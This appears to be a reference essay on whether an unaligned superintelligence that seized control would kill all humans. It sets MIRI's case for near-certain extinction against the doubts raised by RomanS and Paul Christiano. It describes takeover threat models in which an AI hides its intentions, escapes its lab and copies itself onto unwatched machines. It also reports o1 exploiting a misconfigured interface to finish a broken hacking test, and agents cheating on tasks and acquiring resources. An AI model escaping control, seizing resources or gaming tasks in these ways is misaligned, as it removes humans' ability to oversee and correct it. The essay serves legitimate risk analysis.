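# Would an unaligned superintelligence kill everyone? The case for near-certainty and the case for doubt

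## The question and the terms it depends on

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's prospects. One dispute is about whether everyone would die if a machine far more capable than any person pursued aims its makers never intended and gained control of the world. Some writers think this is almost certain. Others accept the takeover, at least for the sake of argument, but put the chance that it would kill everyone at a half, a quarter or less.

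This question is much narrower than whether AI is dangerous. Someone can doubt that such a machine will ever exist and still believe that it would kill everyone if it did. People who expect survivors can still dread the takeover, since those living under a power they cannot remove have lost their say over the future. The question also leaves out much of the harm AI might do. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as routes to catastrophe in their own right. Harmful use, for example, does not require a disobedient AI, because a person can turn an obedient one into a weapon.

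### What the words mean

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence* is an AI far better at nearly all of it than human institutions or the best humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes the terms in roughly this way, but *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses "AGI" for systems much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work, and notes that others would call those systems superintelligent.

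*Takeoff speed* is how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. One possible cause of a fast takeoff is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI improves its own design and each version helps to build a better one. People tend to conflate the two. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, observes that a takeoff can be fast without any system redesigning itself, and that a loop of self-improvement can slow to a halt.

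An AI is *aligned* when it tries to do what its designers or users want, and *unaligned* (or *misaligned*) when its aims differ from what its makers intended. Even a small difference counts. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the deliberately silly example of a system that sets slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

An *AI takeover* has happened once unaligned AI systems hold effectively all power over the world, against human wishes. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, excludes cases where the AIs got their power through deals with humans that they largely honour, and cases where a human group controls the AIs. A takeover does not require a single AI to hold all the power. Carlsmith compares the position of chimpanzees, who have no say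 in how the world goes even though no single human runs it.

*Extinction* means that every human is dead. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a catastrophe that killed billions would not count if anyone survived, and people live scattered across the globe, some of them much less dependent on modern infrastructure than others. Many works use a looser endpoint. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes events that kill "almost all" humans. A comment on the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* compares probabilities of 50% and 99%, but for billions of deaths rather than extinction. In the Redwood Research notes, everyone must be gone within 300 years of the takeover and because of it, but a person whom the AI has rewired beyond recognition without consent counts as dead. Two people with identical expectations could therefore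 report quite different percentages if they used different endpoints.

*Disempowerment* means that humans survive, perhaps in large numbers and in comfort, but permanently lose control over their future. Sienicki and Sienicki consider the loss permanent when humans have no realistic means of regaining influence. Some authors use the word more broadly, as Dung does in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, which gives extinction as an example. Accepting an argument for disempowerment in this broader sense doesn't settle whether anyone dies.

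### Four stages, and why the last one matters

The overall risk of extinction through AI takeover breaks into four stages. Somebody builds a superintelligence; it turns out unaligned; it takes over; everyone dies. Each stage gets a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and the product is the total:

P(extinction by takeover) = P(built) × P(unaligned, if built) × P(takeover, if unaligned) × P(everyone dies, if takeover)

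The final factor is the *conditional probability of extinction*, and it is what the dispute is about.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, a 50% chance that it is then unaligned, and a 50% chance that an unaligned one takes over. The chance of takeover is then 20%. Someone who thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of killing everyone arrives at a 10% chance of extinction. Someone who puts that chance at 99% arrives at 19.8%, nearly double, though the two agree about everything up to and including the takeover. The first person's estimate also leaves a 10% chance of a world where people are alive but disempowered.

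Carlsmith made the best-known staged argument, which has six premises about the period to 2070. Roughly, the premises are that (1) powerful planning systems become possible; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive; (4) some of the unsafe ones seek power in damaging ways; (5) this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity; and (6) that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Because no premise requires anyone to die, his overall estimate cannot settle the four-stage question, and neither can most figures for "doom".

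Multiplying probabilities also magnifies small differences between them. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four layers of protection, each needed only if the ones before it fail: technical barriers, a ban on research, alignment, and human oversight. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. They count near-extinction and the loss of meaningful human choice as destruction, along with extinction, and note that a stricter definition would give a lower probability.

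Each stage of such a calculation needs its own evidence, so a convincing case that AI will be hard to align, or hard to stop, does not establish the last factor. That factor also concerns only the AIs that have taken over, which may be unrepresentative, since an AI with gentler aims might never have tried.

### Two ideas that all sides use

The standard statement of both ideas comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines the *orthogonality thesis* as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. That skill can serve any goal, so a superintelligence might devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the digits of pi. He adds that the thesis would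 hold even if there were objective moral truths that moved any fully rational being to act, because a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them.

The thesis is a claim about what is possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of it, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. He argues first that they can exist as impractical theoretical constructions, and then that they can exist as physical systems. The thesis implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine need not be kind, but it doesn't give the probability that any particular machine will be unkind, which depends on how people build and train it.

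*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that most goals, however different, give an agent reasons to pursue the same few intermediate goals. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi will produce more of them if it keeps running, if nobody rewrites its goal, if it gets better at reasoning, and if it has better technology and more matter and energy to turn into computers. Bostrom argues that even a modest goal can lead an agent to seek a lot of resources. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep checking forever that there really are 32, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it valued. Humans are relevant to such agents both as possible threats and as physical resources.

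He qualifies this claim more than people who repeat it usually do. Rivals may already hold the resources. A new technology may not be worth the resources needed to develop it. The agent may have a high *discount rate*, meaning that it values a gain much less for each unit of time it has to wait, which makes long-term investments unattractive.

Thorstad makes a different objection, that the thesis combines several claims. The first is that power would help an agent reach its goals. A stronger claim is that the agent will pursue power, which does not follow, because agents have many goals and will not sacrifice all the rest to one. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. A still stronger claim is that an AI would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad thinks the argument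 for catastrophe needs this last claim but does not justify it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer part of this. If an AI is superior enough, disempowering humanity may be useful to it and also take little effort, so the effort required would no longer hold it back. Goals with no limit in time or space, such as "maximise pleasure" rather than "have fun tonight", would give it reason to seek extreme rather than moderate amounts of power. They also argue that an AI running on a jumble of learned habits, with no single goal behind them, might still seize power, because the habits that training selects for usefulness may include power-seeking. They present this as a credible case that still needs a great deal of empirical evidence, which seems about right.

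The bank example applies mainly to agents that have scruples. But even the strongest of these claims goes only as far as disempowering people, which keeps them from interfering. The AI would need a further reason to kill everyone, either because it would gain something from their deaths or because their survival would get in the way of something it wants more.

### Indifferent, slightly caring, hostile

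Whether such a reason would carry the day depends on what weight, if any, human survival has in the AI's choices. ("Caring" is shorthand for that weight. It implies nothing about feelings.)

An *indifferent* AI gives no weight to what happens to humans. It can kill people without malice. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with a person in charge of a hydroelectric scheme who floods an anthill without bearing the ants any ill will. A *slightly caring* AI prefers that humans survive, but only enough to spend a tiny fraction of its resources on it. Such an AI is still unaligned and might seize the world. A *hostile* AI wants people dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them, and would go out of its way to do it.

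Much of the disagreement comes from using "unaligned" and "indifferent" interchangeably. For example, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wrote that the more likely scenario is an AI that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal. An AI that doesn't care much about people might still care a little, but his conclusion depends on the assumption that it doesn't care at all.

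The two camps disagree less than they seem to about purely indifferent AIs. Greenblatt, who thinks extinction is unlikely after a takeover, accepts in the Redwood Research notes that all humans would die if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive, whether their own or supplied by outsiders, to keep people alive. People would most likely die as a by-product of industrial expansion. His estimate is lower because he thinks some such motive is probably present and often sufficient. Suppose that half of all AIs that take over are indifferent and kill everyone, and that the other half care slightly and spare some people. The probability of extinction given a takeover is then 50%, even if everyone agrees about what indifference leads to.

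An AI that cared slightly about people might still kill a great many of them while making itself secure, even if it would leave them alone afterward.

### 90%, 99% and 99.9999%

In conversation these three figures all come out as "almost certainly". They are very different claims.

| Chance that everyone dies | Chance that someone survives | Odds on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 9 to 1 |
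| 99% | 1 in 100 | 99 to 1 |
| 99.9999% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 to 1 |

Raising the probability that an unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone from 99% to 99.9999% barely changes the total risk. In the invented example above, it lifts the chance of extinction from 19.8% to 19.99998%. But justifying the higher probability takes much stronger evidence. Someone who starts at even odds needs evidence nine times as likely to turn up if everyone would die as if someone would survive to reach 90%. Going from 90% to 99% takes further evidence with a factor of 11, and going from 99% to 99.9999% takes a factor of about 10,000.

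It is hard to see where a factor like that would come from for an event with no precedent and no possible trial run. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Rose Hadshar surveyed the evidence on the broader danger and, according to Rendall and colleagues, found extreme confidence hard to justify in either direction. Her conclusion covers the whole chain of stages. The last stage alone might be more certain, since it assumes that the earlier stages have already happened.

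Even so, confidence in an argument's conclusion is limited by the chance that the argument contains a mistake. Suppose someone finds no flaw in the case for extinction, but allows a 1% chance that it contains a mistake and would put the odds of survival at 50% if it did. That person can be at most 99.5% confident in extinction. To be 99.9999% confident, they would have to put the chance of a mistake at 1 in 500,000.

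## The case that everyone would almost certainly die

The best-known people who think extinction would be close to certain are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended. They have made much the same argument for many years, and its core is a sentence Yudkowsky published in 2008.

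### From a sentence about atoms to a book

In that sentence the AI neither hates people nor loves them, but they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Yudkowsky was imagining an AI that could use molecular nanotechnology to rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. He thought this would kill everyone unless the AI specifically took account of its effects on living things.

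By 2016 Yudkowsky had expanded the sentence into a list of claims, and he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of them he denied. The list, as Caplan (2016) quotes it, begins with the orthogonality thesis, followed by instrumental convergence and the claim that an AI that wants paperclips would give up some paperclips by leaving a person alive. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Yudkowsky later became more pessimistic about making them nice on purpose. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, ostensibly as a joke, and said it was obvious that humanity would not solve alignment.

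That pessimism was about whether people could align an AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, a short post that he describes as a collection of basic points with nothing new in it, Soares addressed what an unaligned AI would do with people. MIRI's *The Problem* and Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* later made the case more fully. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), who reposted *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, say that they wrote it independently of the book. But Yudkowsky and Soares helped write both, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

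The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques and understanding remotely like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *Book Review*, a long and sympathetic review, quotes that line and the authors' explanation of their confidence. They do not claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or what the headlines will be in two years, which they consider hard to predict, but they think this outcome is an "easy call".

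### The premises

The argument has five:

1. Training gives an AI strange goals that nobody intended.
2. For almost any such goal, the best way to achieve it does not involve living humans.
3. More matter, energy and control would help with almost any goal.
4. Humans who have built one superintelligence could build a rival to it.
5. A superintelligence would be able to act on its goals whether people resisted or not.

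If the claims about training and the uselessness of humans are right, the AI would have no reason to keep people alive. Its need for resources and the threat of rivals would give it reasons to kill them, and its abilities would give it the means.

The case for strange goals starts from how developers make an AI. They write a learning procedure and run it on huge amounts of data, rather than writing in the AI's goals line by line. This produces a network whose workings they mostly don't understand. MIRI calls such systems "grown", not designed, and compares the process with natural selection. Selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who invented birth control. It also gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a decent guide to nutrition until they learned to manufacture junk food.

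Soares draws a further lesson from this in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Someone watching early humans could have thought that they cared about having descendants, or that they cared about other things which happened to lead to descendants. Both theories predict that cleverer humans would reproduce more successfully, so watching them do it could not show which was right. He thinks the good behaviour of present chatbots is equally uninformative, and that it is better to look for cases where the theories predict different behaviour. For example, chatbots feed a user's delusions even though they say, when asked, that such a person should be told to get some sleep. He expects small deviations like this to become large ones as AIs become more capable and have more options.

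The analogy shows that an optimising process can produce goals other than the one it selects for, but not how different they would be. Plenty of people who have access to birth control still want children, so humans have kept something of what selection favoured, and an unaligned AI might keep something of what its trainers wanted. The book claims much more than a slight difference in goals. It says that an AI's mature preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

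### Cows, horses and the best use of a human

MIRI argues that even if nobody can foresee an AI's goals, we should expect people to die, because most of the arrangements of the world that an AI could aim for have no living people in them. It compares being agnostic about the outcome to reasoning that a lottery ticket has a 50% chance of winning because it either wins or loses.

This premise is plausible because it concerns the *best* plan. Humans might be a good way for an AI to get something it wants, but that won't save them if there is a better way. *Book Review* summarises the book's fifth chapter as saying that a superintelligence would have better workers than humans, better uses for their atoms than trading with them, and better pets. Soares suggests that even an AI that enjoyed having something like people around might prefer puppets it could make out of their bodies.

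One objection is that humans far outclass cows and have not killed them all. Soares replies that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The horses that remain are there because some people like them. He thinks cows are still around largely because people aren't yet skilled enough to turn the same matter into something they want more, and that cow numbers might collapse too once laboratories can grow meat. MIRI uses horses to make the same point against the economic theory of comparative advantage, which holds that even a much superior party gains from trade.

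Horses are not extinct, which Soares attributes to a minority of humans being fond of them. The example supports his point that usefulness protects an animal only until something better replaces it, but it also shows that a little affection can be enough for a species to survive.

### Why an AI content with little would not be the last

All of this assumes an AI that seeks a lot of resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) acknowledges that his scenario depends on at least one superintelligence trying to capture all the sunlight, rather than all of them stopping at a few gigawatts each.

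His simplest reason for expecting one that doesn't stop is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or some start-up would carry on. Easygoing AIs would do nothing to stop this, so companies would keep building AIs until one was not easygoing, unless governments agreed to shut the work down.

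He also thinks training pushes in this direction. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer, which requires persisting when an approach fails. Training reinforces whatever leads to a correct answer, including noticing mistakes and trying another approach. Yudkowsky's example is a hacking exercise that OpenAI gave to o1, its 2024 reasoning model. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start because of a fault in the test. o1 scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface on the machine running the test, and used it to launch a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text.

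Yudkowsky sees this as the same skill that makes o1 good at difficult questions. He compares it with Stockfish, the leading chess program, which makes its opponent struggle for every pawn though it has no passions. One could build a version that gives away a pawn or two once its win is secure, but that would be no simpler. The book describes tenacity as a property of "moves that win" more than of a mind.

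There are now more dramatic examples than o1. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe swarms of OpenAI agents that spent the summer of 2026 coordinating to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Training for results seems to produce persistence, but it is less clear that it makes an AI want unlimited resources. A persistent agent might stop once it has finished its task, and an AI could be ambitious enough to prevent anyone from building rivals but have little use for the rest of the solar system.

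Yudkowsky has two more technical replies. The first is that an AI satisfied with "good enough" could still build a successor that is never satisfied, since doing so would also be good enough, so its restraint may not last. The second is that training may leave an AI with a hundred different drives, and if even one is open-ended, the AI will always have a use for more energy. I would find the second reply stronger than the first if it didn't also help the other side, since an AI with a hundred drives is more likely to have one that concerns people.

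### Why Soares calls the answer overdetermined

Soares calls the answer "overdetermined" because he thinks an AI that can always use more resources would have more than one sufficient reason to kill everyone.

The first reason is that the AI could use people's bodies for matter and energy, along with the air, water, food and sunlight that keep them alive. The far greater supply of energy elsewhere wouldn't protect people, because the AI can take that as well. Soares says the relevant comparison is between the energy in Earth's living things and the energy needed to collect it.

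Soares adds that people would be a threat even if their resources were worthless. They may stand no chance against a superintelligence, but they have just shown that they can build one, and the next might be a serious competitor. The AI could try to monitor everyone while they tried to evade it, but Soares thinks that taking them apart would be easier.

MIRI describes another way an AI could kill everyone, even without aiming to. If it built self-replicating machinery at an exponential rate, the heat and waste could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

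Having several sufficient reasons for a conclusion makes it much more certain if the reasons can fail separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of these three has an 80% chance of being enough to kill everyone. If they were independent, the chance that all three fail would be less than 1%. But they are not independent, because an AI that gave enough weight to human survival would have a reason to leave people their resources, put up with the effort of monitoring them and limit the pollution. The three reasons together therefore make it more certain that an indifferent AI would kill everyone, but not that the AI would be indifferent.

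### Whether the AI could do it

MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that their technology would not advance 10,000 times as fast, because experiments take time. But a mind that fast could work like the designers of space probes, who plan at length and run simulations because real tests cost so much. It could also favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which are quicker to test and to multiply. MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its intentions until it could strike decisively, and to pursue several plans at once if necessary.

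Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a superintelligence would kill everyone. In their book's story, an AI escapes from its lab, runs copies of itself on unwatched machines and eventually releases a virus, but Soares thinks a real AI would probably be quicker. He compares the situation to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure of losing but not of which piece would deliver checkmate (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). The comparison fits takeover better than extinction, because a chess player has to trap only one king, while an AI that had already taken over would still have to reach every human.

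### What the argument does not claim

Neither author thinks extinction is inevitable, and Soares says he does everything he can to prevent it. They also don't think every possible superintelligence would kill people. MIRI expects that one could, in principle, be built without these defects. Soares writes that an AI would not kill people if it cared about them and enjoyed having them around more than anything it could make from their parts, but he objects that nobody knows how to build such an AI.

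*But why would the AI kill us?* has an even narrower scope. After readers objected that an AI might care about people a little, Soares added an opening statement that the post concerns only an AI that is "truly indifferent to humanity". He wrote in the comments that the post's argument alone doesn't show that everyone will probably die. That conclusion also requires the premise that AI is unlikely to care about people at all, which he said he wasn't arguing for there. Yudkowsky similarly limits *The Sun is big* to arguing against the idea that the size of the solar system would protect people from an AI that doesn't care about them.

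Soares also conceded more in those comments than his title might suggest. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something roughly like humans, but he expected it to build an improved imitation of them, which he does not count as sparing anyone. He found it plausible that an AI would record people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and said he was not arguing with high confidence against a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. He considered it unlikely that humans would go on living in the ordinary way with the solar system to themselves. Soares would still say that everyone died if an AI destroyed everyone's body and someone later restored a few people.

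### From "likely" to "almost certain"

*Book Review* endorses the book's thesis but would add "probably" before "dies". To justify leaving that word out, Yudkowsky and Soares need more than the premises about resources, rivals and ability. Greenblatt agrees with them about purely indifferent AIs but still thinks extinction is unlikely.

The extra confidence has to come from what they believe about the AI's goals. *Its Favorite Things*, the online companion to the book's fifth chapter, makes two central points, that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. Suppose that every indifferent AI that takes over kills everyone, but that a quarter of the AIs that take over care about people somewhat. Someone 90% confident of extinction would then have to think that 60% of the caring AIs would kill everyone too. For someone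 99% confident, the figure would be 96%.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that few unaligned AIs would care about humans and that most kinds of caring wouldn't help. Soares holds that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. If so, developers who fail at alignment will usually fail at this too. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, calls caring in the right way a narrow target, since an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them first.

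The two claims are stronger together. If only 10% of the AIs that take over cared at all, and only 10% of those left anyone alive, the chance of survivors would be 1%. But both claims depend on the same account of how an AI's preferences form and change, so if that account is wrong, both could fail. The authors are also more tentative here than in their title. They "mostly guess" that AIs will not pick up preferences from whatever concepts appear in their surroundings, and their "top guess" is that survival through one small preference among millions is an illusion. Guesses like these can support the view that extinction is likely, but they are weak support for a probability of 99%.

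### MIRI's figure

MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response, and calls extinction the default outcome if governments do not intervene to halt development.

That condition concerns governments and doesn't assume that an AI has already taken over, so the figure has to cover all four stages, from somebody building a superintelligence to everyone dying. A product of four probabilities can exceed 90% only if each of them does. If the first three were 97% each, the last would have to be almost 99%. MIRI's leadership must therefore put the chance that a takeover would kill everyone higher than the published figure.

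Soares's October 2026 estimate, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade", looks much lower, but it covers only ten years and does not assume that governments will fail to act.

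## The case that death is a serious risk but far from certain

Some people who reject near-certain extinction agree with Yudkowsky and Soares on almost every earlier step of the argument. On 6 March 2023 the LessWrong user RomanS posted a question titled *Are we too confident about unaligned AGI killing off humanity?* RomanS accepts that AGI is possible, that it will eventually be far smarter than people, and that nobody is likely to solve alignment before the first one exists. RomanS also thinks it very likely that an AGI capable of recursive self-improvement will emerge before 2030. RomanS disagrees only about what happens next, writing that the chance of such an AI killing off humanity "may be 90%, but it's not 99.9999%".

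### Ants and sloths

Yudkowsky warns that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else. RomanS replies that ants also contain useful atoms, but aren't worth harvesting because there are better sources. A superintelligence would likewise have better sources of atoms than human bodies.

The AI might instead kill people because they are dangerous to it. RomanS grants that they could be dangerous for a while, since they might switch the AI off, but thinks this period would be very short, perhaps milliseconds. After that, people would threaten the AI about as much as a caged baby sloth threatens the US military, and the AI would have more important things to do than fight them. An AI that killed everyone anyway would have to be stupid or afraid of something that couldn't hurt it, and neither fits with superhuman intelligence.

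RomanS suspects that people believe these scenarios because their love of clever, dramatic fiction leads them to overestimate the likelihood of the most dramatic outcomes. This mistake could keep people from preparing, just as someone who is sure that a nuclear war will kill them won't acquire the bunker that might have saved them. RomanS wants more work on how to survive the arrival of AGI, and on how to keep an unaligned one from becoming hostile to people, as a second line of defence behind alignment.

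The point about fiction is weak because it explains why people might hold a false belief without giving any evidence that the belief is false. The same point could be made against the belief that some people would survive, since stories with a few survivors are at least as popular as stories in which everyone dies. The points about atoms and threats are better, but they remove only two motives for killing people on purpose, and an AI could kill people without having a motive to do so.

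Several commenters pointed out that humans have wiped out many species they never saw as a threat, by clearing forests for farmland and damming rivers. One gave the example of the pygmy three-toed sloth. Nobody is trying to exterminate it, but the near-total destruction of its habitat must look like a deliberate campaign to the sloth. RomanS agreed that there was a serious risk of an AI harming humans in this way and questioned only the extent. Depending on its goals, an AI might take just enough of the Earth to build a rocket to Jupiter, or convert the entire planet into a computer.

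Others argued that humans, unlike ants, could build a rival AI, and that they control chip factories, supply chains and bandwidth that a superintelligence would want. An AI would also start out on Earth, like a person who suddenly appears on an anthill and can't immediately leave. RomanS conceded that a rival AI was a more serious threat than the off switch, but thought that dealing with it might not require killing humans, or at least not all of them. One commenter considered whether an AI could instead take away people's infrastructure or upload the whole civilisation into computers, but thought this needlessly complicated unless the AI had some wish to keep humans alive.

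The claim about milliseconds assumes a compact program that can improve itself about as fast as it can rewrite its code. But if a large neural network needs more and better hardware to improve, the process could take years, and people could interfere throughout. So the argument that an AI would have nothing to fear is strongest if takeoff is very fast, as pessimists are known for expecting.

A more hopeful commenter thought the discussion treated an AI's objectives as all-or-nothing. Training might produce many objectives that come in degrees and apply in different situations. Since humans appear throughout the training data, many of these objectives would probably involve humans. They might not be good objectives, but they could be enough to make the AI do something more complicated than killing everyone. Another commenter agreed that this was likely for AIs based on language models, but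 argued that an AI with a complicated mix of goals might hesitate to improve itself, because it would struggle to pass those goals on intact. An AI with one very simple goal would find that easy, so it could improve faster and overtake the first, and its goal probably wouldn't include humanity.

### Who claims 99.9999%?

One commenter replied that almost nobody thinks an unaligned AGI would be certain to kill everyone. The commenter doubted that even Yudkowsky meant this, and thought that some people might mean 99%. RomanS explained that the impression came from an interview in which Yudkowsky seemed to regard an unaligned AGI as about as deadly as a large-calibre bullet to the head. RomanS took that to mean at least 99%, but admitted that he could not be sure what Yudkowsky thought.

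In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes how hard it would be, with existing techniques, to get an AI whose probability of disassembling literally everyone is less than "roughly 1". That wording is strong but imprecise, since it could mean 99% or 99.9999%.

Some commenters considered even 90% wildly high. One complained that LessWrong users downvote arguments against doom much more readily than arguments for it. If that is right, agreement on the forum is poor evidence of what informed people think. Another saw no good argument for a figure below 5% or above 90%, but didn't think the exact figure mattered, since anyone willing to bet humanity at such odds was "a dangerous lunatic who should be locked up".

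RomanS doesn't explain where the 90% comes from. If a superintelligence had no use for the matter in people's bodies and people posed no threat to it, the figure ought to be much lower. The post is better read as reasons not to be certain of death than as a case for expecting to survive.

### What it would cost to spare everyone

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, thought a takeover reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He was commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares's 2023 post, and complained that Soares had done a bad job of explaining why the chance was nearer 50% than 1%.

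Christiano guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. The fraction is so small because the total includes everything the AI could eventually reach in space.

Most of that gain would come from speed. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a side effect. Christiano finds this much more plausible than death by Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun that would leave the Earth in the dark. He guesses that keeping the planet livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He thinks the delay would be only hours or days if progress were as rapid as MIRI envisions. Using the energy in living things, which Soares had emphasised, would also let the AI develop slightly faster, but Christiano considers this negligible in comparison.

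A very powerful AI would also need only a small share of its resources to protect itself from humans. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious inconvenience from humans to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

If these guesses are roughly right, even a tiny preference is enough to determine whether people live. Suppose that sparing everyone takes a billionth of the AI's resources. A perfectly indifferent AI would kill them to save that billionth. But an AI willing to devote a millionth of its resources to human survival would need only a thousandth of that amount. Likewise, an AI with an equally faint preference for people to be dead would kill them even if it gained nothing else. Christiano calls this "really the crux of the issue" and says that Soares's discussion doesn't address it at all.

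Christiano shows how little he is asking for by calculating that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would willingly spend far more than that on things like preserving the environment, avoiding killing strangers they mostly don't care about, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are pretty sure don't exist.

Humans spend far more than $100 a year on conservation and still drive species extinct. This isn't quite a counterexample to Christiano's argument, because whoever clears a forest usually gains much more from it than a trillionth of their income. But it does mean that a general willingness to spend money on other creatures may not save a particular one if saving it becomes more expensive. The argument holds only if sparing humans would still take very little of the AI's resources when it decides.

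He adds that an AI might have reasons to spare people even if it didn't care about them. Humans value their survival enough to trade much more than a billionth of a universe for it. If some humans kept control of their future, for instance, they could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have some reason to be kind. He also mentions *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), the idea that an agent should give some weight to the values of distant civilisations because its choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose.

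Christiano's sharpest criticism is that Soares has "wildly overconfident psychological models of advanced AI". He says a mind could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it, for good or ill, in many ways, and he knows of no plausible theory that would justify confidence that it wouldn't. He could see the chance that it would care in some such way being as low as 50%, but not 10%.

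None of this comes from a worked-out model, and Christiano says he hasn't thought about the question that much. Still, his estimate of the share of resources needed to keep humans alive could be a thousand times too low without changing the conclusion, because a billionth would become only a millionth. The conclusion depends much more on the claim about psychology.

### What would kill people instead

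Christiano argues that sparing people would take an AI few resources, but he still puts the risk of death at 50% because he thinks other things are more likely to kill people than an AI's indifference.

Conflict between powerful AI systems is at the top of his list. Expanding a few days sooner gains almost nothing for AIs as a whole, since the rest of the universe will still be there, but it can get one AI a much larger share if it is competing with another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stripping the Earth a few days early raises an AI's chance of winning everything by one percentage point. By sparing people, it would then give up a hundredth of everything in expectation, ten million times the billionth it would give up without such a conflict. Caring slightly about people would no longer be nearly enough to make it spare them. An AI could sincerely prefer that people live and still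 kill them all to avoid losing.

The likelihood of such a conflict depends partly on how many AIs there are. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* agreed with Soares if a single AI was in charge of the world, but thought that pretty unlikely. Another answered that several AIs could agree to divide the universe between them and leave humanity out of the negotiations. A third thought several competing groups were plausible, but expected them to work together against humans, as colonial powers did against the peoples they conquered even while constantly fighting each other. These replies suggest that humans would probably be disempowered however many AIs there are. They don't show that the AIs would fight a war over Earth that killed everyone, and if the AIs can settle their differences by bargaining, there is less reason to expect the kind of war Christiano has in mind.

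His second danger is that fairly weak AIs would kill a lot of people during the takeover itself. They might threaten humans to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. They might also find it hard to be sure that humans were no longer dangerous without killing them. Christiano regards this as basically the same problem as war between AIs, because something that matters little to a society as a whole can be crucial to one side in a fight between near-equals. This also changes what we can conclude from RomanS's sloth, since people who are harmless to the AI that eventually rules may have been quite dangerous to the AIs that were trying to take power.

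Third, an AI may want something other than as many resources as possible. It might want to turn the Earth itself into a giant data centre, in which case the rest of the universe is no substitute. It might have a high discount rate and be unwilling to delay its expansion into space by a month. Or it might dislike humans. All of these undermine the estimate of a billionth or less, which assumes a patient AI with no special interest in this planet.

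Christiano thinks the scenario at the centre of Soares's post, in which an AI "literally doesn't care at all" and incidentally kills people for resources, is possible but less likely than any of the other three.
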